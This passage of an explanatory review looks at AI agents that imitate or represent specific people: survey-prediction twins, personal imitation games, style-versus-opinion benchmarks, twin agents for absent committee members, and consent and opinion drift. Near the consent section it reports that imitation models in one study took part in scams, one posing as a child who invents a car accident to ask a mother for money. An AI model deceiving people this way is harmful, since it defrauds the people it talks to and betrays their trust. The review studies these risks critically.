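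Correlations also depend on how researchers calculate them. Peng and colleagues point out that the first version of the interview study reported much higher correlations because it compared answers across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Suppose most people trust doctors more than politicians. A twin that answers like an average American will agree with Joan about this and many similar differences, so its answers can correlate well with hers across questions. That correlation would not show how Joan differs from her neighbour.

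The choice of measure is only part of the explanation. In the latest version of their study, Park and colleagues checked whether their agents' answers were closer to the real person's or to those of a model given no personal information. Agents given demographic facts matched that model on 75% of answers and the person on only 61%. Agents given the interview and other survey answers matched the model on 64% and the person on 73%, so they were clearly closer to the person, unlike the twins in the other study.

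They also report a correlation of 0.64 between these agents' answers and people's on questions with ordered options, compared with 0.76 between people's own answers when they were tested twice. Their method tends to give higher values than an ordinary correlation, but that is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 0.64 and 0.20.

The questions probably account for much of the difference. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers about politics, religion and family from interviews and other survey answers on related subjects. Twin-2K-500 records people's party and ideology but consists mostly of personality and reasoning tests, while the new studies covered topics ranging from luxury shopping to privacy. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's actual answers to the new questions. Even this model's correlation stayed below 0.29, so the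 500 earlier answers seem to contain limited information about these outcomes. Park and colleagues' richer data didn't help either when they tested choices about money instead of attitudes.

A better comparison would collect both kinds of data from the same people and use each to predict both sets of outcomes. For now, Joan's twin seems likely to get her view of the rent cap right if she talked about housing in the interview. If the twin had only her personality scores, it would probably answer much like a typical tenant.

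### Sounding like someone

A model's ability to sound like a person is separate from its ability to express that person's views. Park and colleagues had a model predict people's answers from interview transcripts. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but removed the speaker's phrasing, the share of matching answers fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

By contrast, most tests of imitation measure whether people recognise the speaker. In the Personal Imitation Game (Wellyanto and colleagues, November 2026), an interrogator exchanges messages with two players who both claim to be the same person. All three know one another. They have up to ten minutes to discuss an imaginary problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and then the interrogator picks the real person.

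This is difficult even when everyone is human. Interrogators in groups of friends were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing.

The researchers then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a personality test, a description of the author's writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and a search through about 434,000 messages from ten years of chats. Twenty of the author's friends played without being told that an AI was taking part. In ten rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the interrogator chose the system as the real author seven times. In 20 rounds, it competed with the author, and the interrogators correctly chose the author 13 times.

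The system beat the author's friends 7 to 3 and lost to the author 13 to 7, but chance could explain either result. A fair coin gives a split of 7 to 3 or wider in about 34% of 10-toss trials, and 13 to 7 or wider in about 26% of 20-toss trials. The result against the author also doesn't show that the system was indistinguishable from him, because 20 rounds are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

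The players' comments are more informative than the scores. Several thought the system overdid the author's style by using too many emojis and repeating the same phrases. One friend noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation, whereas the author often saves it for the end. Another called the system incompetent and became suspicious when it ignored the insult, because the author would have argued back. Failing to argue back would be a serious fault in a twin that represents Joan, since it might drop her objection to the rent cap as soon as someone challenged it. The prompt's instruction to stay on topic may be partly responsible.

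Winning this game would still be weak evidence that an agent shares someone's opinions. In the human rounds, most groups judged identity by word choice, typing habits, and how organised or outgoing the person seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, and few people have firm views on a topic like elephant rescue.

In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), people chatted for three minutes and then decided whether they had been talking to someone they knew or to a model imitating that person. Some topics required personal knowledge, such as a favourite holiday, and others mainly tested style, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on the person's messages and gave it a memory of past events, participants accepted it as the real person in 44% of chats, compared with 25% for the best model without fine-tuning and 71%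 for the real people.

The memory seemed to help with content but hurt style. On a 7-point scale of how human the fine-tuned model seemed, the memory raised the average from 3.50 to 4.17 on personal topics but lowered it from 3.48 to 3.19 on general ones. Both changes could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues saw the model force remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong, which would explain the lower style score.

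### When the right voice beats the right opinion

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar division between style and content in *Individual Turing Test*, which used ten years of one volunteer's private messages. The volunteer and five versions of a small Qwen model answered 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about opinions and preferences. Seven of the volunteer's friends ranked the six answers to each question by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile.

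The friends ranked the volunteer's real answers first most often, but the strangers preferred one of the model's versions to the real ones. General Turing-style tests, in which the judges are strangers, can therefore make an agent seem much more like its original than it is. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) makes the same theoretical distinction between resembling a particular person and resembling humans in general.

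Fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, where brevity and informal phrasing matter, while retrieving old messages helped more with questions about opinions. Versions that combined the two methods did best with the friends.

One example shows how judges can reward style over substance. When asked whether big or small cities were more appealing, the volunteer chose big ones because one meets more kinds of people there. The version with only fine-tuning replied that both had their appeal and asked the question back. A version with memory but no fine-tuning said it preferred big cities for their opportunities but sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. This second answer is closer to the volunteer's opinion, but the friends gave it the worst average rank, 3.67, compared with 3.33 for the answer that avoided the question. The gap is too small to prove much, but the example illustrates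 why a test of opinions should ask judges separately whether the answer sounds like the person and whether the person would agree with it.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating content from style. It scored models on six abilities, three for content (keeping to the person's opinions, remembering facts and reasoning as the person would) and three for style (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure). The material came from Chinese social media, Telegram chats and eight novels. In one task, the model had to pick the person's real reply from four options, and in another it had to write the reply itself.

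Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right reply 76% of the time on average. It scored 90% for characters in novels, which it may have read in training, but only 54% for people on social media. Writing replies was harder, and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2.13 out of 5 for similarity to the real reply.

Across the six abilities, models did best on vocabulary and opinions and worst on tone and memory. This suggests that a model may match Joan's opinions more easily than her tone. However, the result depends on how hard the wrong options were to rule out. The paper describes the wrong options for the Telegram chats as real messages in one place and as written by GPT-5 in another. If GPT-5 wrote them, a model could have found the right reply by picking the one that seemed human. The paper's conclusion also lists stable opinions as a weakness of current models, although its results put opinions among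 their strengths.

Du and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three human annotators on 50 of the social media questions. GPT-5 got 60% right and the annotators averaged 64%, a difference of two questions. The annotators did not know the social media users, so the comparison is not evidence that a model understands someone as well as a friend does.

### Agents that must not pass for the person

In these imitation tests, an agent succeeds when people mistake it for the person it imitates. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, would count that as a failure. They propose "twin agents" that represent a person's knowledge and views to colleagues when that person is away, but should never impersonate or act on behalf of that person.

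Suppose Joan sits on the committee of a tenants' association and misses a meeting. Her twin agent tells the others that she would accept a rent cap if it expired after two years, which surprises one colleague. The agent may have an incomplete picture of Joan, the colleague may not know her views as well as he thinks, or the model may have made something up. The colleague can't tell which explanation is right, because all three fit what the agent said.

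Andersson and Elmqvist argue that people can learn when to trust most AI systems by seeing when those systems make mistakes, but that colleagues have no independent way to check what an absent person thinks. This is too pessimistic, since colleagues can usually ask the person when they return, though that may be too late if, for example, a committee has already voted.

Their most practical suggestion is to link the agent's claims to things the person wrote. The committee can check a claim like "Joan proposed a two-year limit in her email of 3 March", but "Joan would probably accept a two-year limit" is a guess, and the agent should label it as one. The suggestion is part of a system the researchers are still building, so nobody yet knows whether colleagues would check the sources or just trust an agent that cites them.

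### Correcting what a delegate said

Another safeguard is to let people correct their agents. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where agents take part in group discussions for their users. An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then joins discussions at intervals the user sets, often without the user present. In each discussion, it writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks statements the group might adopt.

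Users can read and edit the notes, opinions and rankings, or withdraw an opinion. Each week, the website emails them about one of their agent's actions, prioritizing the actions most likely to misrepresent them.

Few users used these controls. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the website and had submitted an opinion revised one. The rest may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, but it seems more likely that many never checked them.

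There is some evidence that the agents did not express their users' own views very well. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity in meaning of 0.745 to other opinions in the same discussion, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user present began with the same words. Agents with longer notes about their users did not produce more distinctive opinions.

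This measures variety rather than accuracy. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agreed to an extra interview may have had more unusual views. It would have been better to ask users whether they agreed with a random sample of their agents' opinions.

The similarity fits what Peng and colleagues found, since in both cases the model's default answer seems to have outweighed much of what it knew about the person. It also suggests that the agent should ask Joan about the rent cap before speaking for her, even if that saves her less time. If she corrected it afterwards instead, she would have more to check with each discussion it joined.

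### Consent, and the other people in the data

A person who agrees to an interview may not agree to everything a twin might later do with it. Park and colleagues did more than most to address this. They told participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from the interviews than current ones can. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask to have their data removed, and only academic researchers may use it.

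These terms cover research, but an agent that speaks in public raises further issues. Joan might be happy for her twin to discuss rents but not her religion. Andersson and Elmqvist recognise that the represented person's consent matters as much as the colleague's trust, but they leave it for later work. It would be better to settle consent first, because Joan bears the consequences of what her agent says.

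Consent is harder still when the data includes other people. The archive in the Personal Imitation Game contained conversations with 2,949 people, including former partners and friends who have since died, and these people had not explicitly agreed to its use. Wellyanto and colleagues point to their safeguards. Only the lead author read the original messages and removed sensitive conversations, and the system replaced names with codes. They did not train a model on the messages, and they destroyed the processed archive afterwards. However, removing names makes it harder for the system to recall shared experiences.

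Shi and colleagues followed a stricter rule by using only messages from people who had agreed. They still built a fairly convincing imitation, though the rule would exclude much of a ten-year archive. Interviews can also include information about people who haven't consented. Park and colleagues used an interview with questions about arrests of family members and friends, and if Joan mentions her brother's arrest, her consent doesn't count as his.

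In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a person's Apple messages. Critics objected mainly that the people on the other end of the conversations are not notified and cannot opt out. Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging services to notify these people and let them refuse access to each conversation. They concede that asking permission now would not work for everyone whose messages are in old archives.

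Some people will build imitations of others without permission. Shi and colleagues found that 500 training examples were enough for a small model to do about as well as the best model that had not been fine-tuned, and that training cost less than $5. All the models they tested eventually took part in scams. In one conversation, a model playing someone's child invented a car accident and asked the mother for money. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a takedown procedure for unauthorised clones, similar to the one for copyright. This would help only after someone had discovered a clone, and victims might already have sent money by then.

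### When people change their minds

Even an accurate twin that Joan has approved will go out of date. Park and colleagues compared their agents' answers with those people gave in the summer of 2024, within weeks of being interviewed. Their results therefore don't show whether an agent built from a 2024 interview would still agree with the same person in 2026.

Adding older data doesn't always make a persona more faithful. Guo and colleagues gave their best version the volunteer's messages from the most recent year, then added progressively older ones. Its answers became more similar to the volunteer's until it had about eight years of messages, then slightly less similar. This measured similarity in wording, not agreement, but old opinions could make a persona less accurate in the same way as old habits of speech.

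Brunet argues that the best clone would change in the way its original would have changed. It need not make the same choices as Joan, since chance events also affect people, but each possible response should be as likely from the clone as from her. The definition is appealing but almost impossible to test, because there is only one Joan and nobody can observe how she would have turned out in other circumstances. It may also be the wrong goal for an agent that speaks for her, since she won't want it to change its mind about the rent cap if she hasn't changed hers.

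Brunet's idea of a "delegate", a partial clone with a limited task and lifespan that leaves a short record when it finishes, is more promising in practice. Joan could authorise one to speak about the rent cap until the vote. Her opinions would have less time to change, so her colleagues would have less reason to wonder whether the delegate was out of date.

When a user edits an opinion on Habermolt, the software cannot distinguish a correction of the agent's mistake from a change of mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user, because the two cases need different treatment. If Joan used to support rent caps and now opposes them, her agent's earlier statements were right at the time, but if the agent misunderstood her, they were wrong and need correcting too. At present, a correction to the agent's notes affects only its future contributions. If Joan's agent had wrongly supported rent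 caps in three discussions, she would have to find and correct each one herself.
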